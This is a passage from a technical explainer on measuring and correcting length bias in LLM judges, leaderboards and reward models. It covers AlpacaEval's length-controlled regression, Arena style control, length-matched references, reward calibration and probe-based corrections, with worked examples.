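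The difference may be smaller than it appears, because the human averages were noisy. Contreras compared random halves of the ratings for each model and estimated a reliability of 0.31, where 1 would mean no noise. Random noise in one measure reduces a correlation by a factor equal to the square root of that measure's reliability. Correcting for it gives

0.44 / √0.31 ≈ 0.79

which is close to the judges' 0.87. With only 25 models, the estimates are also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected human correlation runs from 0.08 to 0.73. The judges may have relied on length too much, but people may have relied on it almost as much.

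Residualization would be a poor choice for verbosity in either case. A correlation of 0.87 means that a straight-line fit on word count explains about 76% of the variation in the judges' average ratings. Subtracting that fit would leave a measure of how verbose a model seems for its length, so a model that routinely added pages of unrequested background could receive an average score.

Length mattered much less for responsiveness, which Contreras defined as addressing the user's specific situation instead of giving a generic answer. Across individual responses, the judges' responsiveness ratings correlated only weakly with length, formatting and exclamation marks, with no correlation stronger than 0.16 in either direction. When averaged by model, the judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, and at 0.58 after Contreras controlled for all three features, so adjusting for length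 would have changed little.

It also would not have removed another difference between the judges and people. Contreras compared the ratings with each model's answers to a questionnaire about its own behaviour. For responsiveness, these self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with the human ratings, or 0.67 and 0.30 after the same controls. The evidence for a difference is weak, since the comparison without controls was only just significant (p = 0.042) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits. If the difference is real, the judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions reflect some common notion of responsiveness that the human ratings do not, and the measured surface features do not explain it.

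### Defining the trait before measuring it

Before collecting any scores, evaluators can decide how length should count. They can start with a typical prompt and a short answer, list the kinds of text a model might add, and state whether each addition would increase the trait, decrease it or leave it unchanged. The table gives some possible definitions.

| Trait | Counts as more | Counts as none | Counts as less |
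|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ignoring reading time | A missing step or a needed warning | Repetition or irrelevant facts | Misleading advice |
| Helpfulness, including reading time | A missing step or warning that is worth the time | Text worth exactly the time it takes to read | Repetition, irrelevant facts or misleading advice |
| Empathy, as understanding of the user's feelings | A remark that shows why this situation is painful | A practical fact | A remark that dismisses the feeling |
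| Sycophancy, as the strongest endorsement of a false claim | A stronger endorsement | More praise of the same strength | A correction that withdraws the endorsement |
| Verbosity, as unrequested information | Background that the user did not ask for | Information that the user asked for | Nothing |

The definition also has to name the task, because a detail that an essay needs may be a distraction in an e-mail. Evaluators should write it before scoring so that they cannot choose the version that favours a particular model. People who know the trait can then try the definition on a sample of real additions. If they often disagree about how to classify an addition, the definition or the prompts need more work. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer.

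How an evaluator should interpret the effect of added text depends on whether that text changes how much of the trait a response has. If it never does, any change it causes in the score is bias, and the evaluator can try to remove all of it. If any extra text counts as more of the trait, as it may for verbosity, removing the effect of length removes part of what the evaluator set out to measure. For helpfulness, additions of the same length can count differently, so the evaluator needs to consider what the added text says as well as how long it is.

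## How is length removed from a pairwise win rate?

To compare two models as if their answers had the same length, evaluators can either fit a regression to the judge's verdicts and use it to predict the pairwise win rate with no length difference, or have the judge compare answers that are already similar in length.

### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first, because people had a similar preference for longer answers. The public leaderboard then showed that models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not work on people. Dubois and colleagues therefore set out to estimate the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

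They model the chance that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on instruction *x* as

P(m beats b) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · κ_x )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The three terms inside the brackets are:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- **Length:** *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of *d* across the instructions. The coefficient φ sets how strongly length moves the verdict, and each tested model has its own.
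- **Instruction:** κ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. The baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks, for example, which would make coding instructions hard to win. ψ_m − ψ_b is the extent to which this model's results follow that pattern.

Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred.

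Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions from the verdicts on all models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1. They then hold those difficulties fixed and estimate the other terms for one model at a time, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change any other model's score. With 120 models, there are 1,165 numbers to estimate from 96,600 verdicts.

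The last step is to set the length term to zero, calculate the probability for each instruction and average the results:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over *x* of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · κ_x )

The estimate of φ comes from comparing instructions where the model wrote much more than the baseline with instructions where it wrote less. This comparison cannot show whether the longer answers won because the judge is biased or because they were better.

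### A worked example

Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The predicted win rate is then σ(0.81), or about 69%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to σ(0.2), or about 55%.

The table gives the same calculation for other lengths.

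| Length difference, in standard deviations | Predicted win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 39.9% | 55.0% |
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| +1 | 69.2% | 55.0% |
| +2 | 72.5% | 55.0% |
| +3 | 73.0% | 55.0% |

The first standard deviation of extra length adds 14 points, and the third adds only half a point.

The length-controlled rate keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. The first is identity: a baseline compared with itself scores 50%. The model and instruction terms vanish because the coefficients are the same, and the length term vanishes because the lengths are the same, which leaves σ(0) = 0.5. The length term vanishes here because the formula divides the length difference by its standard deviation without first subtracting the average difference. If it subtracted the average, as standardization usually does, two answers of equal length would give a nonzero length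 term.

The second property is symmetry, which means the two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%. Swapping the models reverses the sign of every term, including the length term, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the sign of the total turns the win probability into its complement, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). In the example, the baseline would win about 31% of the time before the adjustment and 45% after it.

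Evaluators can also use the fitted terms to change the baseline without collecting new verdicts. If two models have model terms of 0.2 and −0.3 against the same baseline, the first should beat the second with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%, again ignoring the instruction term.

### Truncation and regularization

A developer could exploit this regression by keeping the few answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and truncating all the others to a few characters. The full-length answers win and the truncated ones lose, so shortness almost perfectly predicts a loss. The regression then fits a large φ, and setting the length term to zero gives a high win rate, as if the truncated answers would have been as good as the others at full length.

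When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They responded by adding regularization, a fitting penalty that grows with the size of a coefficient. With a weak penalty on φ, the model term accounts for poor performance first, and the length term accounts only for what is left. This reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The penalty had no perceptible effect on models whose developers had not tampered with the answers.

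### What the adjustment changed

Dubois and colleagues tested gameability by giving the same models three versions of each prompt: the standard version, one asking for as much detail as possible, and one asking for a concise answer with all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline.

| Model | Raw win rate, from concise to verbose | Length-controlled win rate, from concise to verbose |
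|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The adjustment helped less with the other models. Claude 2.1's gain from being verbose instead of concise fell only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues report a larger improvement because they use a normalized standard deviation, which fell from 26% to 10%. The adjustment raised most of these scores, so the same spread in points became smaller relative to the scores.

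Low gameability is not enough to make a score valid. A benchmark that gave every model 50% would have zero gameability, but it could not distinguish between models. Some change in the score is also correct when a longer answer adds useful detail.

On the leaderboard, the adjustment mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models trained on preference data fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that developers of open models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias.

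They also compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the length correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on random resamples of the data, gave p = 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The Arena ranking was also an imperfect target, because it was not adjusted for length at that time.

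### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Five months later, the Arena's operators applied a similar regression to the human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) was prompted partly by puzzling results, such as the high rank of the small model GPT-4o-mini. The site already ranked models with a Bradley–Terry model, and LMSYS, the research group that ran it, added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ( strength_A − strength_B + λ · length feature + formatting terms )

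The length feature is a normalized version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the length difference by the combined length makes it relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a ratio of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two differences alike.

The formatting terms use the same kind of ratio for headers, bold text and lists. LMSYS fits all the terms together, then ranks the models by their strengths alone.

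Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A lead of one unit in normalized length would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the formatting coefficients then included part of the effect of length.

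The choice of terms changed the rankings considerably.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

An adjustment for length alone would have moved GPT-4o-mini down by two places instead of five.

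AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas the Arena estimates one for all models. A shared coefficient is harder for one developer to manipulate because it depends on votes about every model. It can also adjust the score of a model whose responses are almost always longer than its opponents', since the estimate draws on contests between other models. However, it assumes that extra length gives every model the same advantage, which would be wrong if one model's extra text were useful detail and another's were padding.

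LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with substance. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers that are also more likely to be correct. Style control would then remove some credit for correct answers.

The site, now called Arena, still uses the method and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search in August 2025, after finding that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A length coefficient estimated from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

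Developers have added other features to the same kind of regression. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now Arena), added emoji counts and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in votes from a new source, conversations that had begun with a single model. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

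### Arena-Hard

LMArena also maintains *Arena-Hard-Auto*, an automatic benchmark with an LLM judge. In its first version, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 500 difficult user queries with answers from an older GPT-4. An optional style control step adds the length and formatting terms to the analysis of the judge's verdicts.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used this option to check whether an improvement came from style. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model on a reward model's scores for chat prompts, and another on automatic checks of its answers to mathematics problems. The chat-trained copy wrote longer answers and led on Arena-Hard by 79.4% to 64.2%. With style control, it led by 77.0% to 62.8%. The gap shrank by only one point, so length and formatting, at least as the regression measures them, explain little of the lead.

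The second version, Arena-Hard-v2, includes creative writing as well as hard prompts, and evaluators can add a length term to its verdicts in the same way. Some also report length separately. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses Arena-Hard-v2 with GPT-4.1 as judge to test methods for training models to write less, and lists each model's average number of tokens alongside its scores.

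With their method, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 59.3 on the hard prompts, compared with 60.2 after training on quality alone, and used about 32% fewer tokens on average across three benchmarks. Reporting the score and token count separately is more transparent than a single adjusted score because readers can decide whether the reduction in tokens is worth losing 0.9 points. However, it does not correct any bias in the judge. The token counts also include the models' reasoning as well as their answers.

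### Matching answers by length

Hu and colleagues change the answers that the judge compares, rather than predicting what would happen at equal length. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to every AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word interval from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same interval, so it compares a 450-word answer with a reference of between 400 and 600 words.

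Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO made the TÜLU 2 models write longer answers, raising the 70B version's average from 184 words to 267.

| TÜLU 2 model | Gain from DPO on AlpacaEval | Gain from DPO on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
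| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the improvement remained when the references were of similar length. Between a sixth and a third of it disappeared.

The two methods can give different results for the same answers. Hu and colleagues used both to score their concise answers, their detailed answers, and answers to a third prompt that called for rich, relevant and logical detail. People also judged the matched pairs.

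| Style of answer | Length-controlled win rate | AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | AdapAlpaca, people as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Rich, relevant and logical detail | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The third prompt did not raise GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate above the 50% that its ordinary answers score. But the answers it produced were better than references of similar length when measured with AdapAlpaca.

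Hu and colleagues argue that the length-controlled rate is unreliable because it is far from human preference. People preferred the concise answers to ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. But those people compared short answers with longer ones, and the length-controlled rate is an estimate for answers of equal length, so the two figures should differ. Human verdicts on length-matched answers are a fairer comparison. They differ from the length-controlled rate by 5.6 points for the concise answers and 9.5 for the third style. This comparison is still imperfect because the AdapAlpaca references are different texts from AlpacaEval's baseline answers.

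### Extrapolation and lost data

A regression is most reliable when the evaluated model has written many answers about as long as the baseline's. Without such answers, the adjusted win rate depends on the shape the regression assumes for the length effect. Hu and colleagues show this by scoring their five sets of reference answers against AlpacaEval's usual baseline, whose answers average 364 words.

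| Average length in words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The adjustment hardly changes the score of the set whose length is closest to the baseline's, as it should. Between the last two rows, the raw rate falls by 4 points, but the length-controlled rate falls by 18.

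The very long answers may really have been worse, but the formula could produce such a drop even if they weren't. If nearly every answer is far longer than the baseline's, tanh(d / s) is close to 1, and the verdicts determine only the sum of the model term and φ. Without the instruction term, a win rate of 67% requires a sum of about 0.7. That could be a model term of 0.7 and a φ of 0, which gives an adjusted win rate of 67%, or a model term of −0.57 and a φ of 1.27, which gives 36%. Regularization favours the smaller φ, but that preference comes from the fitting procedure and isn't evidence about the judge.

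Matching avoids this problem by using only comparisons between answers of similar length, but such comparisons may be rare. A simple related method, the length-balanced win rate, splits the existing pairs by whether the model's answer is longer or shorter than the baseline's, then averages the two groups' win rates. If a model wrote the longer answer for 780 of the 805 instructions, the other 25 would determine half of its score. Reversing one verdict among those 25 would move the score by 2 points, compared with 0.12 points in an ordinary win rate.

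Dubois and colleagues compared this method with their own and with a length-normalized win rate, which divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Gain from truncating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
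| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The length-balanced rate was very easy to exploit. If a developer truncates every answer except a few excellent ones that are slightly longer than the baseline's, those longer answers win almost every time, and the average of the win rates for longer and shorter answers approaches 50%. The length-normalized rate resisted truncation best, but two models' scores against each other may not add up to 100%.

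AdapAlpaca loses no data, because it supplies a reference for every interval up to 1,000 words. However, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or shortening an answer to fit an interval can change how good it is, so the references may differ in quality as well as length. A 900-word answer may look strong because GPT-4 Turbo had to pad the reference. AdapAlpaca also matches lengths only coarsely. It can compare a 210-word answer with a 390-word reference, while it compares answers of 199 and 201 words with references from different intervals.

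Regression is safer when many of a model's answers are close to the baseline's length, because it can use all the verdicts without extrapolating far. If hardly any are, evaluators need new reference answers of suitable length, and should check that those references are equally good before comparing scores across length intervals.

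## How is length removed from the score of a single answer?

Length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts comparisons with a baseline, and its regression requires data on which model wrote each answer and which instruction the answer was for. A reward model scores one answer at a time, often without either piece of information. Evaluators can still adjust the score if they can estimate how much of it comes from length. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount per character, while others estimate the amount from the scores.

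Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the same prompt. Answer A has 1,000 characters and a reward of 2.0, and answer B has 2,000 characters and a reward of 2.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B's lead of 0.6 gives it about a 65% chance of being preferred to A. Each length-correction method attributes a different share of that lead to B's extra 1,000 characters.

### A fixed penalty

A length penalty charges every answer at the same rate α:

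adjusted reward = reward − α · length

Huang and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, which they took from earlier work. At that rate A loses one point and B loses two, so B goes from leading by 0.6 to trailing by 0.4.

The same length penalty can have very different effects on different reward models because their scales differ. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the internals of reward models, compared two models on the same kinds of answer pairs. The rewards of the two answers typically differed by 4 to 10 points with a Skywork model, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 points with ArmoRM. If one answer is 500 characters longer, a penalty of 0.001 points per character lowers its score by half a point. Half a point is at least five times the typical difference for ArmoRM, so the shorter answer would nearly always win. For the Skywork model, it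 is at most an eighth of the typical difference and would change few verdicts.

Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used reward models to rank the chatbots on AlpacaEval. The penalty improved most of the rankings, but it made one reward model's ranking worse and had no useful effect on another's. The right penalty rate also depends on the answers. RewardBench tests how often reward models prefer the better of two answers, and about 60% of its pairs differ in length by less than 600 characters. On AlpacaEval, fewer than 40% do, so the same rate has a larger effect there.

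### Linear residualization

Residualization estimates the rate from the reward model's own scores. The evaluator collects many scored answers and fits a straight line by least squares:

reward = a + b · length + residual

The slope is

b = Cov(length, reward) / Var(length)

and the residual becomes the adjusted score. A positive residual means that the answer scored higher than this reward model usually scores answers of that length.

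Suppose the fit gives an intercept of 1.2 and a slope of 0.5 points per 1,000 characters.

| Answer | Length | Reward | Reward predicted from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 2,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

B's adjusted lead is 0.1, and its chance of winning falls to about 52%. The intercept affects both answers equally, so only the slope matters for the comparison. If the reward model's scale were ten times as large, the slope would be too, which solves the main problem with a fixed penalty.

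Least squares guarantees that the residuals have no linear correlation with length in the data used for the fit. This would be true even if longer answers really were better, so zero correlation after the adjustment is not evidence that the adjustment was right.

The residuals also depend on which answers the evaluator included in the fit. Adding a new batch can change the slope and therefore the adjusted scores of A and B. Evaluators who want to compare scores over time need to fit the line once on a fixed reference set and use that same line for every later batch.

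The relationship between length and reward may also not be a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that rewards rose almost in proportion to length for short answers and then levelled off. Their fitted curve bent at about 100 tokens and sometimes fell slightly after that. A single line fitted to all of those answers would be too shallow for the short ones and too steep for the long ones.

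### Post-hoc reward calibration

Huang and colleagues replace the straight line with a flexible curve. They assume that the reward *r* for an answer *x* has two parts:

r(x) = r\*(x) + b(|x|)

Here r\* is the calibrated reward, which they want to recover, |x| is the answer's length in characters, and b is a bias that depends on length alone. The difference between two answers' rewards is then

r(x₁) − r(x₂) = [r\*(x₁) − r\*(x₂)] + [b(|x₁|) − b(|x₂|)]

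The evaluator sees only the left-hand side. To estimate the bias, Huang and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **Zero average margin:** E[r\*(x₁) − r\*(x₂) | |x₁|, |x₂|] = 0. Whatever two lengths the evaluator picks, answers of one length are on average exactly as good as answers of the other.
- **Sufficient density:** There are enough scored answers near every length to estimate an average.
- **Smoothness:** The bias changes slowly with length, so answers of nearly the same length have nearly the same bias. (The formal condition, Lipschitz continuity, puts a limit on how steep the bias curve can be.)

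The method depends mostly on the first assumption. Suppose answers of 2,000 characters have an average reward 0.5 points higher than answers of 1,000 characters. The longer answers might be better, or the reward model might be biased. Under the assumption, longer answers are no better on average, so the whole 0.5 points must be bias. B can still be better than A, because the assumption is only about averages. But if longer answers are in fact better on average, the method removes that improvement along with the bias.

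The other two assumptions let the evaluator use answers of similar length when few have exactly the same length. In the simplest version, Huang and colleagues average the rewards of all answers within a fixed range around each length. A wide range hides real changes in the bias, while a narrow one leaves too few answers to average. This version sometimes failed badly. When applied to rewards derived from the chatbot Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, it lowered their RewardBench score from 71.5 to 49.9, about what guessing would give.

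Their main version uses LOWESS, a standard method for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points. For each answer, it works as follows:

1. Select a fixed fraction of the scored answers, taking those closest in length to this one.
2. Give each selected answer the weight (1 − (d / D)³)³, where *d* is its difference in length and *D* is the largest difference in the selection. An answer of identical length gets a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge gets 0.67, and one at the edge gets 0.
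3. Fit a straight line to the weighted rewards and read off its value at this answer's length.
4. Reduce the weight of answers whose rewards are far from the curve, then fit again. An answer more than six times the median distance from the curve gets no weight at all. The repetition keeps a few unusual rewards from bending the curve.
5. Subtract the curve's final value from the answer's reward.

If the curve is at 1.7 for 1,000 characters and 2.2 for 2,000, B leads A by 0.1, the same as with the straight line. If the curve had begun to flatten and rose by only 0.2 between those lengths, B would lead by 0.4.

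The procedure needs no human labels and no access to the reward model. Huang and colleagues adjusted 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor and found that a few hundred scored answers were enough for a useful correction.

They also adapted it to an LLM judge that gives the probability *p* that one answer beats another. They converted that probability into a difference in reward with the inverse of the logistic function, log(p / (1 − p)), and used the curve to predict this difference from the difference in length. For example, a probability of 65% becomes a difference in reward of about 0.62.

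### What calibration achieved

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Calibration with LOWESS raised the average score by 2.93 points, and applying the fixed penalty before calibrating raised it by 3.11 points. A few models' scores fell, by at most about one point. Calibration changed few verdicts for reward models that showed little preference for length.

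| Method | Average absolute correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.293 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.209 |
| Local averages | 0.039 |
| LOWESS | 0.023 |
| Fixed penalty, then LOWESS | 0.023 |

Adding a penalty to LOWESS should not help. LOWESS fits local straight lines, so it should absorb any penalty proportional to length and return the same adjusted scores. The extra 0.18 points must come from some detail of the implementation. Evaluators have little reason to combine the two, particularly as the combination made seven of eight reward models easier to game on AlpacaEval than LOWESS alone did.

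RewardBench also favours any method that lowers the scores of long answers. Huang and colleagues point out that always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on the full benchmark and about 90% of the time on its Chat Hard section. Part of the gain may therefore arise because the shorter answer is more often the better one in RewardBench, and evaluators cannot expect the same gain where longer answers are more often better.

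An experiment with the strength of the correction supports this reading. Huang and colleagues multiplied the estimated bias by a constant γ before subtracting it (this γ is unrelated to the one in the causal diagram):

adjusted difference = original difference − γ · estimated difference in bias

A γ of 1 removes the whole estimated effect of length. The best average result on RewardBench came at 1.4, which leaves the scores biased toward shorter answers. For A and B, a γ of 1.4 would subtract 0.7 from B's lead of 0.6, and A would win by 0.1. The choice of γ can therefore change which answer wins, and Huang and colleagues suggest setting it from prior knowledge of how length relates to quality in the task.

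The AlpacaEval tests did not reward brevity in the same way. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 chatbots, then compared the rankings with human votes in Chatbot Arena. Calibration generally improved the agreement about as much as the length-controlled regression did. It also reduced gameability to between 9.0% and 11.8%, compared with 12.1% to 37.8% for the fixed penalty. The penalty had little effect on the reward model Eurus-RM-7b, whose gameability was 37.8% with the penalty and 11.8% with LOWESS.

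They also used calibrated rewards to choose training examples for chatbots. With one reward model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on examples chosen with the original rewards had a length-controlled win rate of 41.0%, and its answers averaged 2,438 characters. The version trained on examples chosen with calibrated rewards had a win rate of 50.5%, and its answers averaged 1,858 characters. The shorter answers were apparently no worse by this measure, although the measure has its own correction for length.

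### Subtracting a verbosity score

ArmoRM, the reward model with the very small scale, has a built-in correction. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small additional network uses the prompt to set the weight of each rating in the overall score. Safety might count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem.

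Most of the ratings rose with verbosity. The weights cannot be negative, so the network had no way to cancel this tendency in the overall score. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each rating before combining them:

adjusted rating = original rating − λ · verbosity rating

Each rating has its own λ. They choose the value that makes the Spearman correlation between the adjusted rating and the verbosity rating zero on UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. Spearman correlation compares the order of the answers on two measures, so it does not require a straight-line relation. With the more familiar Pearson correlation, the right λ would be

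λ = Cov(original rating, verbosity rating) / Var(verbosity rating)

which is the slope from linear residualization, with verbosity in place of length.

Evaluators who measure several traits can follow this design by fitting a separate λ for each trait, since a judge's helpfulness scores may depend more on verbosity than its correctness scores do. They can also keep the λs fixed after the first fit, so that an answer's adjusted score doesn't depend on the other answers in the batch. However, the correlation with length is guaranteed to be zero only on UltraFeedback, and may be positive or negative on other kinds of prompts.

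Unlike a character count, a verbosity rating could in principle distinguish a long answer full of needed detail from one full of padding. But if the rating goes up for both, subtracting it also lowers the detailed answer's helpfulness score. Like Huang and colleagues' method, the subtraction assumes that the trait is unrelated to the quantity being removed.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. The two also differ in their training data and in how they combine ratings, so the comparison does not show how much the verbosity correction contributed.

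### Removing length inside the reward model

An evaluator who can run the reward model, and not just read its scores, can change the model's hidden state *h* before it produces a score. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the last layer converts into the reward. *One Bias After Another* (March 2026) looks for a direction in the space of hidden states that represents length and removes that direction from *h*.

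To find the direction, the researchers took correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and had a language model rewrite them at two to three times the length. They averaged the hidden states of the long versions, subtracted the average for the short versions, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction *p*, which they call a probe. The correction removes whatever part of *h* lies along it:

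corrected h = h − (p · h) p

In two dimensions, if *p* is (1, 0) and *h* is (3, 4), the corrected state is (0, 4). The reward model's unchanged last layer then computes the reward from the corrected state.

The researchers then repeated their test of whether reward models prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. DeBERTa had done better with verbose solutions, but the newer models did worse with them. They attribute the newer models' result to training data that developers had curated to remove length bias.

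| Reward model | Accuracy with concise solutions, before and after | Accuracy with verbose solutions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The correction lowered DeBERTa's rewards for verbose solutions and raised the newer models' rewards for them. Accuracy on concise solutions changed little, but DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to roughly chance, so its apparent skill on them had come almost entirely from length.

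The AllenAI model's rewards rose with length on RewardBench 2, even though the model was biased against verbose mathematical solutions. Residualizing on that benchmark would have lowered its rewards for long answers and could have made this bias worse. The probe slightly raised the rewards of long answers, and the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

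The researchers also compared their method with Huang and colleagues' calibration in a setting where a reward model picks the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. Across all prompts together, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended, but the results were different among answers to the same prompt.

| | Original reward | Calibration | Probe |
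|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Average absolute correlation within a prompt, mathematics | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answer, mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

A curve fitted to all prompts together reflects both how reward changes with length among answers to the same prompt and how prompts that draw long answers differ from prompts that draw short ones. On the mathematics problems, all five reward models gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question after calibration, though length had made little difference to most of them before. A likely reason is that hard problems draw longer solutions that are more often wrong. The fitted curve would then fall with length, and subtracting it would raise the scores of long solutions to every problem.

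The example's slope of 0.5 may be right for a collection of answers to many prompts, but A and B answer the same prompt. If the slope among answers to that prompt were only 0.2, B's adjusted lead would be 0.4. Evaluators who have several answers to each prompt can estimate the slope among answers to the same prompt by subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before they fit the line.

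Nearly all of the probe's gain in mathematics came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less for the other four models. For AlpacaEval, the researchers built new probes from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. Those answers differ in content as well as length, so the probe direction may have included some useful detail. The mathematics probe isolates length better because both versions of a solution are correct, but text that is unnecessary in a mathematics solution may be useful in medical advice.

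### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also train the reward model to depend less on length. This approach relies on assumptions similar to those behind adjusting finished scores, but evaluators who only have access to the scores cannot use it.

Zhao and colleagues begin with an ordinary reward model and train a small second network to predict its rewards from length alone. This network learns the curve that rises steeply and then levels off. They then continue training the reward model with a loss that has two parts:

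loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |correlation of reward with the fitted length curve|

The first part rewards agreement with human choices, and the second penalizes any remaining relation with length. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time, so that the curve stays up to date as the reward model changes.

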